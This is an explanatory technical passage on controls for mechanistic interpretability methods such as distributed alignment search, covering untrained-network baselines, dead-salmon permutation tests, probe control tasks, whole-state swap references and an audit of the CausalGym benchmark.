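The two smallest trained models are a different kind of negative control, because they have learned a good deal about language but not how to do IOI. Sutter and colleagues could still align the algorithm with them, although the scores were lower than for the same models before training.

Sutter and colleagues suggest that small language models saturate late in training, meaning that their performance stops improving or gets worse, and that their hidden states become highly anisotropic. The states for different inputs then all point in nearly the same direction, and the information that distinguishes two sentences occupies a small part of each state. Training may therefore make that information harder for the map to extract.

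They offer this as a possibility, and none of their experiments isolates it. Subtracting the average state and rescaling the remaining directions to equal spread before fitting the RevNet could test it. Both steps are invertible, so they preserve the information in the states. If the scores of the trained 31M and 70M models then rose to match those of the untrained versions, anisotropy would be a good explanation. If they stayed low, the cause might be in the later layers, which training could have made harder to steer towards the right name.

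A model that fails a task may still encode the variable. A small Pythia model could encode whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA but not use that information when it predicts a name. Its IIA would then partly reflect a variable the model does encode. This is very unlikely with random weights, so the untrained model is the cleaner control, even though it resembles the network under study less closely.

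Wu and colleagues met a similar ambiguity within a single model. They collected 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly and used these prompts to test the alignment for the algorithm with two price checks. The highest IIA was 0.71, although Alpaca's accuracy on these prompts was zero. Scores across layers and positions had a correlation of 0.84 with those on ordinary prompts. Wu and colleagues suggested that Alpaca used the same internal mechanism on the prompts it got wrong and narrowly missed the correct answer.

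The correlation gives them some support, since a map that built the answers from scratch would be unlikely to succeed in the same places. The figure of 0.71 is harder to judge. A random rotation or an untrained model, scored on the same 1,000 prompts, would be a fairer comparison than zero, because a network that always output "yes" would match many of the counterfactual labels on a yes-or-no task.

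### How to read the untrained score

Subtracting the untrained score from the trained score does not correct for the map's share of the result, as the Pythia results show. For the 31M and 70M models the difference would be negative, which would imply that training removed a variable the untrained network never had. For the 410M model it would be about zero, although that model solves the task and may well use the variable.

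The untrained score measures what a class of maps can achieve with a given architecture, data set and training budget. If it is near 100%, a high score on the trained network is no evidence for the algorithm, because the method would produce a high score whether or not the algorithm was there. A researcher then needs a less flexible map or a different test to find out whether the trained network implements the algorithm. With rotations, for example, Sutter and colleagues found that IIA in the 410M model follows the model's own accuracy much more closely during training. IIA still sometimes exceeds that accuracy, which suggests that even a rotation may learn part of the task.

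A low score on an untrained network is only partly reassuring, because training gives a network many features besides the variable in question, and a map can use those too. For example, the circuit discussed earlier stored left equality and the final answer, and the map computed right equality by comparing them. An untrained network doesn't store the final answer, so the same map might fail on random weights and succeed on the trained circuit, even though that circuit's output never depends on its stored left equality in an ordinary run.

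A high score on random weights can therefore discredit a result outright, but a low score rules out only the simplest explanation, that the map works from activations that merely record the input.

### Ways to randomize a network

Replacing trained weights with fresh random ones removes every effect of training, including those unrelated to the task. For instance, training changes the size of the weights, which can make hidden states easier or harder for a map to use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of interpretability research, therefore lists full randomization as one of several comparisons, along with resetting individual blocks of the network, rotating a representation at random, and using partly trained checkpoints. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer is another option.

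| Comparison network | What it keeps | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh weights | The architecture | Could the map score this high without any training of the network? |
| Shuffled weights | The architecture and the values of the trained weights | Does the arrangement of the weights matter, or only their size and spread? |
| Some blocks reset | Everything learned in the other blocks | Which part of the network does the score depend on? |
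| Representation rotated at random | Distances and angles between hidden states | Are individual neurons special? |
| Early checkpoint | Whatever the network learned first | Did the score appear together with the ability? |

Resetting blocks is particularly useful for interventions because a swap divides the network into the layers before it and the layers after it. If a researcher resets only the later layers and a newly fitted map still scores well, the score does not depend on those layers having learned to use the variable. Resetting only the earlier layers tests whether the network needed to compute the variable. A random rotation is a good control for methods that swap individual neurons, but it is little use for DAS. If the next layer undoes the rotation, the network behaves as before and DAS can absorb the change into its own matrix.

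Checkpoints have the advantage of coming from the same training run. The 410M Pythia model begins to learn the IOI task only at around step 3,000. With an eight-layer RevNet, Sutter and colleagues found near-perfect IIA at every checkpoint they tested, starting from the random weights. IIA was therefore high before the model could do the task, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that IIA measures the mechanism behind that ability.

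An early checkpoint doesn't necessarily fall between the random and trained networks. With a four-layer RevNet, IIA dipped at step 1,000. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the model was then relying too heavily on unigram statistics, which describe how often each token occurs regardless of context. The hidden states of such a model have little effect on which token it outputs, so a map has trouble steering it. A researcher who used only this checkpoint as a control might conclude from the low score that the method was safe, even though it scores higher on random weights. It is better to report several checkpoints along with the untrained network.

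### The dead-salmon test

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. They had tested a very large number of spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

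*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* borrows the name "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still returns an explanation. Its minimal example ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights and averaged each sentence's hidden states over all tokens. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive or negative, at the usual 5% significance level. A simple probe trained on the same averages also predicted this label on held-out sentences with better than trivial accuracy.

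The correlations are individually weak, and a standard correction for testing many directions should remove them. The probe is harder to deal with, and its problem is closer to that of alignment maps. A random network keeps different words apart, so its hidden states carry information about whether a review contains "dreadful" or "wonderful". The probe does detect this information, but its success is not evidence of what BERT learned. Correcting for multiple tests will not help, because the effect is large compared with chance and stops looking large only when compared with a randomized network.

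The paper therefore proposes changing the null hypothesis, the default explanation that a statistical test is designed to reject. The new null is that the score is no better than the same method gets from randomized computation, rather than no better than guessing. The test compares the finding on the trained network with findings from networks that have the same architecture but random weights. Applied to probing, it eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller. The paper cites earlier work on probes as a forerunner. For circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a network that carry out a task, it identifies the hypothesis tests by Shi and colleagues (2024) as the closest existing practice.

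A simple version for alignment maps would run as follows.

1. Fix the statistic in advance, for instance the average IIA on held-out pairs over five fits of the map.
2. Calculate it for the trained network.
3. Create m untrained networks, fit new maps to each, and calculate the same statistic.
4. Count the untrained networks that score at least as high as the trained one, and call the number k.

The p-value is then

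p = (1 + k) / (1 + m)

If the trained network were just another draw from the same pool, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With one untrained network, p therefore cannot fall below 0.5. Reaching 0.05 takes nineteen, even if they all score lower than the trained network. This is practical for small networks. Geiger and colleagues report that fitting a rotation to their equality network took less than ten minutes on one graphics card, so fitting one to each of nineteen networks would take about three hours. For a language model, the computation required is a more serious obstacle.

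The ranking also shows the ceiling effect in the IOI results. If the untrained Pythia models score 100%, no trained model can score higher, and p stays at 1 however many networks the researcher adds. The test therefore has no power to detect that a trained model uses the variable with that map.

Rejecting the null shows only that the trained network scores higher than random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such artifacts a low bar and distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. The explanation may vary with the sample or the random seed. Even the best available explanation may fit the network badly. Several incompatible explanations may fit equally well. Finally, the measurement may concern something other than the claim, as when a probe detects a concept that the network never uses.

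Ordinary statistics deals with the first of these, and comparison with random networks deals with much of the last. Neither helps with incompatible explanations that fit equally well, which the paper considers the deepest problem. In the equality network, both the algorithm with two equalities and the one with only left equality could beat every random network. For causal methods, the paper attributes this to overdetermination. A network may have several separate pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, so different explanations can all pass. The paper recommends testing the network with more targeted interventions, since a better null hypothesis can't distinguish between explanations that all beat it.

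### Best runs, average runs and error bars

The figure of more than 80% for the untrained equality network is the best of five runs with different random seeds. Geiger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues similarly report the best of three runs. For their main comparison of maps on the trained equality network, Sutter and colleagues report the best of ten runs, the mean and a 95% confidence interval.

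Wu and colleagues justify taking the maximum by noting that gradient descent can get stuck, so a poor run may reflect a failure to find a good rotation that exists. If the question is whether any good map exists in the class, the best run is the right one to use. But the maximum tends to rise with the number of runs even when nothing else changes. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16, and the best of ten 1.54. With a standard deviation of 5 points, going from three runs to ten raises the expected maximum by about 3.5 points.

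Comparisons with random networks can also use the maximum, provided that both networks get the same number of tries, including tries at other layers and token positions. Wu and colleagues searched seven layers of Alpaca but only the first layer of the untrained LLaMA, so Alpaca had many more chances to produce a high score. This probably doesn't explain Alpaca's large lead over the dummy, but a smaller lead would be hard to trust. The mean measures how well the method works in a typical run, and a wide gap between the mean and the maximum shows that the result depends on a lucky start.

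Confidence intervals can also describe different kinds of uncertainty. IIA is a proportion, so with n independent test pairs its standard error is √(IIA × (1 − IIA)/n). At an IIA of 80%, the 95% interval is about ±2.5 points with 1,000 pairs and about ±0.6 with 19,200, the size of the test set that Geiger and colleagues built for the equality task. This interval covers only the choice of test pairs, with the network and the map held fixed, so it can be very narrow even when another random seed would change the score by ten points.

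Repeating the fit with new seeds also captures the uncertainty from training the map. Geiger and colleagues did this on the same frozen network each time, so their runs don't measure how much the score would vary between trained networks. For a claim about "networks trained on this task", or a comparison with untrained networks in general, the sample size is the number of networks, so adding test pairs can't make up for having only one network.

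### Networks with a planted variable

All of these controls test for false positives. A method can also miss a variable that is present. A low score, such as those in the earlier search for the carry digit, is therefore evidence that the variable is absent only if the method would have found it had it been there. To check this, researchers need a network that they know contains the variable.

The smallest example is the two-neuron network for "p and q" from the first section. Swapping single neurons missed p, but swapping after a rotation found it. The network's designers wrote its weights by hand, so they know the first result is a false negative. No experiment on an ordinary trained network could show this with the same certainty.

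Larger networks of this kind are either compiled or trained. Tracr, for instance, compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the network contains the program's variables by construction. In interchange intervention training, the researcher decides in advance which coordinates should hold a variable, such as left equality, then swaps those coordinates between base and source runs and adjusts the network's weights until the outputs match the counterfactual labels. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers with known internal structure, trained with a stricter version of this procedure.

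Geiger and colleagues point out that interchange intervention training and DAS use the same kind of training objective. Interchange intervention training fixes the coordinates and trains the network, while DAS freezes the network and trains the map. A low loss means only that the network and the map together now behave like the algorithm, and it does not indicate which of the two was trained.

When the map is a RevNet, fitting it differs little from interchange intervention training. Placing the RevNet, the swap and the inverse RevNet between the frozen layers of a random network creates a larger network whose middle section trains on counterfactual labels. Interchange intervention training is designed to create causal structure, so it would be surprising if this failed completely. On this view, the high scores on untrained networks show that training succeeded in creating the structure within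 the map.

Networks with planted variables can also test whether a method detects algorithms that the network doesn't run. The builder knows which algorithm the network runs and which alternatives it doesn't, even if the alternatives give the same answers on every input. A good method should give the planted algorithm a high score and the alternatives low ones. This test is stricter than one that uses random weights, because the network can do the task and the map can draw on all the features that come with that ability.

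The strength of a high score as evidence depends on both how often the method misses variables that are present and how often it gives high scores to absent ones. Suppose a method gives a high score for 95% of the variables that are present and 90% of those that are absent. A high score then multiplies the odds that the variable is present by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so it is almost no evidence. If the rate for absent variables fell to 5%, the factor would be 19. A very flexible map can find every planted variable and still be useless as a detector, so without a matching test on networks that lack the variable, success on planted networks is only weak evidence that the method works.

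Planted networks have their own weakness because someone chose how they store the variable. A compiler tends to give each variable its own clean direction, and interchange intervention training usually assigns it a fixed set of coordinates. A rotation should find either easily. Success confirms that the code and the optimizer work, but it does not guarantee success on ordinarily trained networks, which may store variables in messier ways.

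A researcher could make the test harder by taking a network with a planted variable, passing its hidden state through a known invertible non-linear function that mixes the variable with other information, and undoing the function before the next layer. The network would behave exactly as before, but the variable would have a curved encoding. A rotation should fail to recover it, while a RevNet with enough capacity should succeed. Applying the same function to an untrained network would show how much of the RevNet's success depends on the planted variable. Making the function gradually more complicated would show how expressive a map must be to recover a variable that is really there, and whether a map that expressive already produces false positives on random weights.

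## Control tasks and interventions that are not fitted to the behaviour

Researchers can apply the same method to an untrained network, which removes whatever the network learned. They can also keep the trained network and replace the labels with arbitrary ones to see whether the method fits those just as well. Or they can swap activations in the trained network without fitting the swap to the output, and see how much of the effect is left.

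### Random labels for probes

Control tasks with arbitrary labels come from research on probes, which may learn a task themselves instead of decoding the answer from the hidden state. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how accurate a probe could become by memorising words. They used ELMo, a recurrent language model whose representation of each word depends on the sentence it appears in.

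The real task was to choose among 45 part-of-speech tags. The control task assigned each word type (distinct word in the vocabulary) one of the same 45 tags at random. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. The random tags had roughly the same frequencies as the real ones, so that guessing would be about equally accurate in both tasks. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, so it can't beat chance on words missing from the training data.

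A second pair of tasks concerned sentence structure. The real task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control task randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. The table gives Hewitt and Liang's percentages for probes with default settings. A bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying one word's representation by a matrix and then by the other word's representation. The other two non-linear probes are small neural networks.

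| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real structure | Random structure | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | – | – | – |
| Bilinear | – | – | – | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

(The paper's text credits the bilinear probe with a selectivity of 16.7, but that figure belongs to a version trained with dropout, which sets random inputs to zero during training.)

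Adding a hidden layer to the part-of-speech probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. The extra capacity therefore went almost entirely into memorising, and the tiny gain on the real task is not evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech non-linearly. On sentence structure, one probe did slightly better on the random rules than on the real ones.

Low selectivity shows that a probe could have scored well by memorising words, but doesn't prove that it did. Most English words usually take the same tag, so a probe can get many tags right by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang also used the control task to choose better probes. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 left accuracy on the real tags at 97.2% and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6.

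*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a random labelling may itself be recoverable from the representation. The tags are random, but each depends only on the word's identity, which a useful representation will usually encode. Control accuracy therefore reflects both how much the probe can memorise and how easily the word can be identified from the representation.

Selectivity is safer for comparing two probes on one representation than for comparing two representations. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's layers, a linear probe on the first layer had slightly higher accuracy on the real task than one on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Both probes were linear, so their capacity can't explain the difference. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

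### "Dog" and "give"

The same worry applies to DAS, because it trains on the outputs it is later scored on. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapted the control task to interventions. Its benchmark tests Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on 29 tasks, nearly all on English grammar. In one task, the base is "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and the source is "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". An intervention succeeds if it makes the model continue the base with "are".

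All the methods swap the hidden state along a single direction, so the intervention size is 1, but they choose that direction differently. DAS trains the direction to make the source's continuation probable. A linear probe gives the direction that best separates singular from plural subjects, and difference-in-means subtracts the average hidden state of one class from that of the other. Neither the probe nor difference-in-means uses the swap's effect on the output to choose the direction.

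Arora and colleagues score a swap by its log odds ratio. Write y_b and y_s for the correct continuations of the base and the source, p for the model's probabilities on the base before the swap, and p* for those after it. The score is

log [ p(y_b)/p(y_s) × p*(y_s)/p*(y_b) ]

A score of 0 means that the swap did nothing. Suppose the model first gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" 0.1, and after the swap gives them 0.1 and 0.6. The odds were 8 to 1 for "is" and are now 6 to 1 for "are", so the score is log(8 × 6) = 3.87.

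The control task keeps the same sentences but replaces "is" with "dog" and "are" with "give". The researcher trains DAS again, now to make the model produce "give" after a swap from singular to plural. Suppose the swap raises the probability of "dog" from 0.0002 to 0.05 and that of "give" from 0.0001 to 0.30. The control score is log(2 × 6) = 2.48. Subtracting this from the original task's score gives a selectivity of 3.87 − 2.48 = 1.39.

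The overall score uses the best-scoring part of the sentence in each layer and averages over layers and tasks. The published results for four of the nine model sizes are below.

| Model size | DAS | Probe | Difference-in-means | DAS selectivity | Probe selectivity | Difference-in-means selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 160M | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.23 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
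| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

Before the correction, DAS is far ahead. Its score of 9.95 means the odds are multiplied by about 21,000, compared with about 31 for the probe's score of 3.42. After the correction, DAS's score in the largest model falls to a quarter of its original value, below both other methods. The probe is more selective than DAS at every size from 160M up, and difference-in-means is more selective than DAS from 1.4B up. Arora and colleagues conclude that access to the model's outputs during training explains much of DAS's advantage.

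The correction barely changes the scores of the other two methods, because a probe and a difference of means depend only on which sentences are singular and which are plural. Replacing the continuations doesn't change those classes, so both methods return the same direction, which has little effect on "dog" or "give". Their selectivity can exceed their raw score, because the direction may happen to favour the wrong arbitrary token. The control thus isolates what DAS gains by fitting the output.

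This control is still weaker than the one for probes. Hewitt and Liang broke the link between a word and its grammatical class, so the real property couldn't help the probe. Here the control scrambles only the output side of the variable and leaves the input side intact, because the sentences are still sorted by a real property. If the model represents whether the subject is singular, DAS can find that representation and redirect it to new words. A high control score then shows that DAS can attach a variable to any output, but not that it could have created the variable. The control also has only two labels, so there is very little to memorise.

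Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they can't replicate the original design exactly, because the word in the varying slot already determines the label in their tasks. A closer analogue would divide the subject nouns into two groups at random, regardless of grammatical number, and train DAS to produce "is" for one group and "are" for the other. But a hidden state with hundreds of coordinates usually has some direction that separates any grouping of a few dozen words, so the objection about word identity would still apply in full.

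When the scores are odds ratios, an intervention can also look more selective just because the model is more confident in its ordinary answers. In the worked example, the swap leaves the odds at 6 to 1 in both tasks. The selectivity of 1.39 comes entirely from the model's preferences before the swap, which were 8 to 1 in the real task and 2 to 1 in the control.

### When part of a state does more than the whole

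Testing a method on arbitrary labels estimates what it could do on a different task. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) instead use a reference on the real task, the whole-state swap, which replaces the entire hidden state at the place where the researcher intervenes with the source's. The swap requires no training, so its effect is what the network itself does with the source's state.

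CausalGym already included this comparison. Its "vanilla" method swaps the whole state, rather than leaving the model untouched, and is scored in the same way as the other methods. In the published tables, DAS scored higher than vanilla in 251 of 261 entries, one for each task and model size, and its score was typically two to three times as high. The six other methods together scored higher than vanilla in 112 of 1,740 entries, usually by about 3%.

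This looks impossible at first, since DAS swaps one direction of a state that the whole-state swap replaces completely. A two-dimensional example from Tanyel and Ayvaz explains it. Write Δ for the source state minus the base state, and w for the sensitivity of the output to each coordinate. To a first approximation, replacing the whole state changes the output by w·Δ. Swapping only along a direction d of length one changes it by

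effect(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

Let Δ = (1, 0), so the two inputs differ only in the first coordinate, and let w = (1, 1), so the output depends equally on both coordinates. Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does swapping only along the first coordinate. A third option is to swap along the direction halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5° to each.

| What the researcher swaps | Change in the state | Change in the output |
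|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1, 0) | 1 |
| The halfway direction | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Everything except the halfway direction | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The partial swap has a larger effect than the whole swap because it raises the second coordinate by 0.354, although that coordinate is the same for both inputs. The rest of the swap lowers it by the same amount. This negative effect appears only because the researcher split the change along a slanted direction, not because a separate mechanism in the network suppresses the answer.

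In general, the effects of orthogonal directions add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect can exceed the whole's only if the remaining parts together push the output the other way. A larger effect doesn't mean that the part isolates the variable more cleanly. In the example, the direction that isolates it perfectly scores 1, and the slanted one scores more because it changes the state in a way that the inputs don't.

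How large the excess can get depends on the angle θ between the average change in the state and the direction that the output reads. When all input pairs share the latter direction, the best single direction exceeds the whole by a factor of

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45° this factor is 1.207, as in the table. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° just before the output of real language models, in tasks with two possible answers, which gives a factor of about 3.3. At 90°, the whole-state swap does nothing, but the best direction still has an effect. A single direction found by a rotation is enough to produce these results, without an expressive map.

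Comparing a partial swap with a whole-state swap needs care in tasks with more than one variable. In the hierarchical equality task, a whole-state swap scores only about 50% because it replaces right equality along with left, so a good partial swap should score higher. A higher score is suspicious when the counterfactual label is the source's own answer, as in CausalGym, because then nothing from the base input needs to be preserved.

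### The part played by the objective

DAS normally minimises cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the probability of the counterfactual label rises, until the model is nearly certain. The slanted directions have a larger effect, so this objective favours them. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation by changing only the objective.

They first intervened on the last token's hidden state after the final layer. The next word depends on the input only through that state, so swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input, which is called the total effect here. When trained with cross-entropy, DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 usable combinations from 14 models and 90 tasks, with medians between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect depending on the model. They then started from the same initial directions and trained DAS to match each pair's total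 effect, penalising the squared difference. The median result was 3.0% away from the target. The network, the inputs and the type of map were the same, so the training objective accounts for the excess.

In the IOI task with two names, DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 13 cases when tested on sentence templates held out of training. This happened because the extra push is common to all inputs of the kind the direction was trained on. A direction that generalises well can therefore still overstate what the network does.

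Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the pairs in CausalGym's agreement tasks so that the base and source differed only in the number of the noun. DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases, by about as much as before. The original pairs often differ in the noun as well, which might reduce the effect of the whole-state swap by partly cancelling the change of number. However, changing only the noun had no effect on average.

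No single place inside the network carries the whole effect, so the reference has to be measured at each place. In six small models, DAS was significantly stronger than the whole-state swap at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of layer and part of the sentence, by a median of 0.14 times the total effect. For example, the model should sum up the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it" as "great" or "terrible". At the word "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the whole-state swap had 0.09 times the total effect and DAS had 0.86.

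Much of that excess comes through attention, which lets one token draw information from earlier ones. A fitted direction can make the last word attend strongly to "cherished" even if the source's real state would not. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this by fixing all later attention weights at their values from the base run. Across all the places they tested, this removed 58% of DAS's excess, whereas the whole-state swap kept 90% of its effect.

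Training DAS to match the total effect does not solve the problem inside the network. DAS trained on that target still exceeded the whole-state swap, by a median of 0.09 times the total effect, because the target required each place to produce alone an effect that the network produces only through several places. The excess largely disappeared when the target was the whole-state effect of the place itself, but setting that target requires first measuring the whole-state effect, which is the number that matters.

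The excess does not require training either. Outside the IOI tasks, the difference-in-means direction and the direction of the output's average sensitivity, neither of which involves training an intervention, gave 0.88 and 0.93 times the summed effect of whole-state swaps. The direction halfway between them gave 2.11 times the summed effect of those swaps. Cross-entropy leads DAS to such directions, but they can also be constructed by hand.

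Just before the output, the excess persisted beyond single directions, at intervention sizes from 2 to 64. In IOI with twenty names, one direction could not reach the total effect, but DAS exceeded it in every case at size 16 and above. A larger intervention can therefore raise the score without revealing more of what the network does.

IIA shows only some of this, because it doesn't measure the margin by which the right answer wins. In 317 of the 1,103 cases with an excess before the output, DAS and the whole-state swap both got every test pair right, so their IIA was identical. Inside the network, DAS had significantly higher accuracy than the whole-state swap at about half of the places where the effect of DAS was too large.

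### The audit of CausalGym

While re-examining the benchmark, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that its released code swaps the token positions of the base and source, so the program looks in each sentence at the position meant for the other. This makes no difference if the two sentences have the same number of tokens up to that point, as they do in ten of the 29 tasks. In the other 19, the error affects between 12% and 100% of training pairs, and the program may read the wrong word or the padding after the end of the sentence.

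They corrected the positions and re-ran the code on five Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters. On the 19 affected tasks, the median score for difference-in-means rose from 0.58–0.78 of the whole-state score to 0.96–0.98, and the probes reached 0.96–1.00. DAS, which they retrained, still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as the whole-state swap and beat every other method on each of these tasks.

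The error made the simpler methods look worse than they are, but it didn't create DAS's lead. With the correction, a plain difference of averages transmits nearly as much as the whole state does. The selectivity figures quoted earlier also come from the released code, so the same caution applies to them. In the published tables, DAS is more selective than the whole-state swap on the median task only in the two smallest models.

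A better location doesn't explain DAS's lead either. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's maps in six models and, in each layer, looked at the part of the sentence where DAS did best. Whole-state swaps had about the same effect there as where they worked best, so nearly all of DAS's lead was excess over a whole-state swap at the same location.

Read alone, one DAS map could suggest that Pythia-1b still relies on a sentence's first word after the model has already moved that word's information elsewhere. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", the word "No" allows the sentence to continue with "any". Arora and colleagues had concluded that the model passes this information from "that" to "has" and then to the main verb, and whole-state swaps confirm that path. But from layer 6 to layer 8, DAS also found an effect of 1.1 to 1.4 times the total at "No" itself, where whole-state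 swaps gave at most 0.06. Holding attention fixed removed at least 97% of DAS's effect.

A score above 100% can also be noise. Tigges and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction for sentiment in Pythia-1.4b had 109.8% of the effect of a complete swap. Tanyel and Ayvaz got 114.7% with the same code, but their uncertainty range was 85% to 137% once they allowed for the choice of the best layer. The range included 100% in six of seven models and lay below it in the other.

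### Reporting a whole-state swap

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that anyone who reports a fitted intervention do the following.

1. Measure the whole-state swap at the same place, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence, and keep the larger contribution. Some effects need two words to change at once.
2. Divide the fitted effect by that number. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the choice of direction.
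3. If the whole-state swap has no reliable positive effect, don't treat the fitted effect as evidence that the network uses this place.

In every case, they also repeat the fitted swap with attention held fixed. All this takes at most five model runs per test pair and no training. The results below are for four places in the film review, as multiples of the total effect.

| Place | DAS | Whole-state swap | DAS with attention held fixed | Interpretation |
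|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.30 | No excess |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 | Mostly excess, through attention |
| Last state before the output | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | Excess, but not through attention |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | 0.01 | No evidence that the network uses this place |

The check rules out one error, crediting the network with an effect that only the chosen direction produces. It is about the size of an effect and can't identify the variable that causes it. In the two-dimensional example, swapping along w gives (1.414)(0.707) = 1, the same as swapping along Δ. Both match the whole-state swap exactly, although the two directions are 45° apart and the input changes the state only along Δ.

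A variable may also be stored in a state even when the whole-state effect is near zero. The network may not use the variable, or may use it in a way that another change cancels. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that the output receives only the net effect. The net effect measures how much the location contributes to the output, but not what is stored there.

The arithmetic is less helpful for expressive maps, because the parts must add up to the whole only when the directions are at right angles, and the parts found by a RevNet need not meet that condition. A whole-state swap is still a valid reference if the counterfactual label is the source's own answer. It does not provide a ceiling for the equality task and other tests with several variables, where the expressive maps scored highest. The experiments inside the network also used only single directions.

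### Random interventions of the same size

The simplest way to test whether any swap of the same size would have worked is to swap along a random direction. In CausalGym, random directions gave average scores between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with 3.94 to 10.74 for DAS.

The additive rule explains why random directions have so little effect. If the effects of all D directions in a full set sum to the whole-state effect, a random direction has 1/D of that effect on average, and a random subspace of size k has k/D. In a state with 2,048 coordinates, a single random direction should have about 0.05% of the whole-state effect. Beating this baseline shows that the choice of direction matters, but almost any sensible choice would beat it. Like the random rotation tried on Alpaca, a random direction can't show what fitting alone would achieve.

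Random interventions are more informative when they match the real one in other respects. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, intervene on features, which are units that a separately trained network uses to re-express a language model's activations. They study Gemma-2-2B on prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". Fixed rules sort the features into groups such as "Texas" or "Austin" by how they respond to a few short test prompts, without using the results of any interventions.

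The groups were tested by suppressing one state's features, amplifying another's, and checking whether the model named the second state's capital. With Texas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, the model switched to "Austin" in 40 cases. With groups that a person had labelled for Texas, it switched in 38.

For the first control, Birardi and Paulo drew random features from outside the labelled groups, with the same number in each layer. None of the 49 swaps worked, so changing that many features in those layers is not enough to redirect the model. Because random features may have no bearing on the prompt, they also tried the features with the greatest estimated influence on the output, regardless of label. This worked in only 6 cases, even though these features had between 1.09 and 2.93 times as much total influence as the labelled ones. Total influence alone therefore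 does not explain why swapping the labelled groups worked.

The comparison also has to account for searching. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo tried up to seven combinations of groups and several amplification strengths, and counted the best result. In their comparison across four subject areas, they gave the random features the same kind of search, so extra attempts can't explain the difference.

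Neither control shows that the model reasons from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Some of the labelled features directly promote the word "Austin", so amplifying them could produce the answer without any reasoning about states. The feature groups for the city, the state and the capital can be changed separately, which would help to distinguish these two explanations. But the reported success rate of 72.8% over all 2,450 pairs of states counts whichever combination worked best for each pair, so it does not distinguish them.

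### Controls that differ only in the label

The two conditions can be matched more closely, until they differ only in their label. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) come close to this in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, which tests two language models on 25 reasoning tasks. They ran each question twice, asking once for written reasoning and once for only the answer. They then copied hidden states from the written reasoning, one at a time, into the last position of the answer-only prompt. A state counts as "recovering" if the model then answers correctly and as "failed" if it doesn't.

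A linear probe could distinguish recovering states from failed ones. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random recovering state above a random failed one, averaged 0.84 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. States from the same piece of reasoning resemble one another, so Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all the states from each question together when they split the data into training and test sets. Otherwise, the probe could have labelled a state "recovering" because it resembled training states from the same easy question. Probes also beat chance on other tasks in 587 of 600 combinations for each model, so a cue specific to one task is unlikely to explain the results.

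For each question, they next averaged the recovering states and, separately, the failed states. Both averages come from the same reasoning at the same layer, so the failed average is a closely matched control. LLaMA's untouched direct prompt gave 46% correct answers. Turning the prompt's last hidden state towards the recovering average raised this to 80%, while turning it towards the failed average lowered it to 9%. The gain therefore does not come from inserting just anything from the written reasoning.

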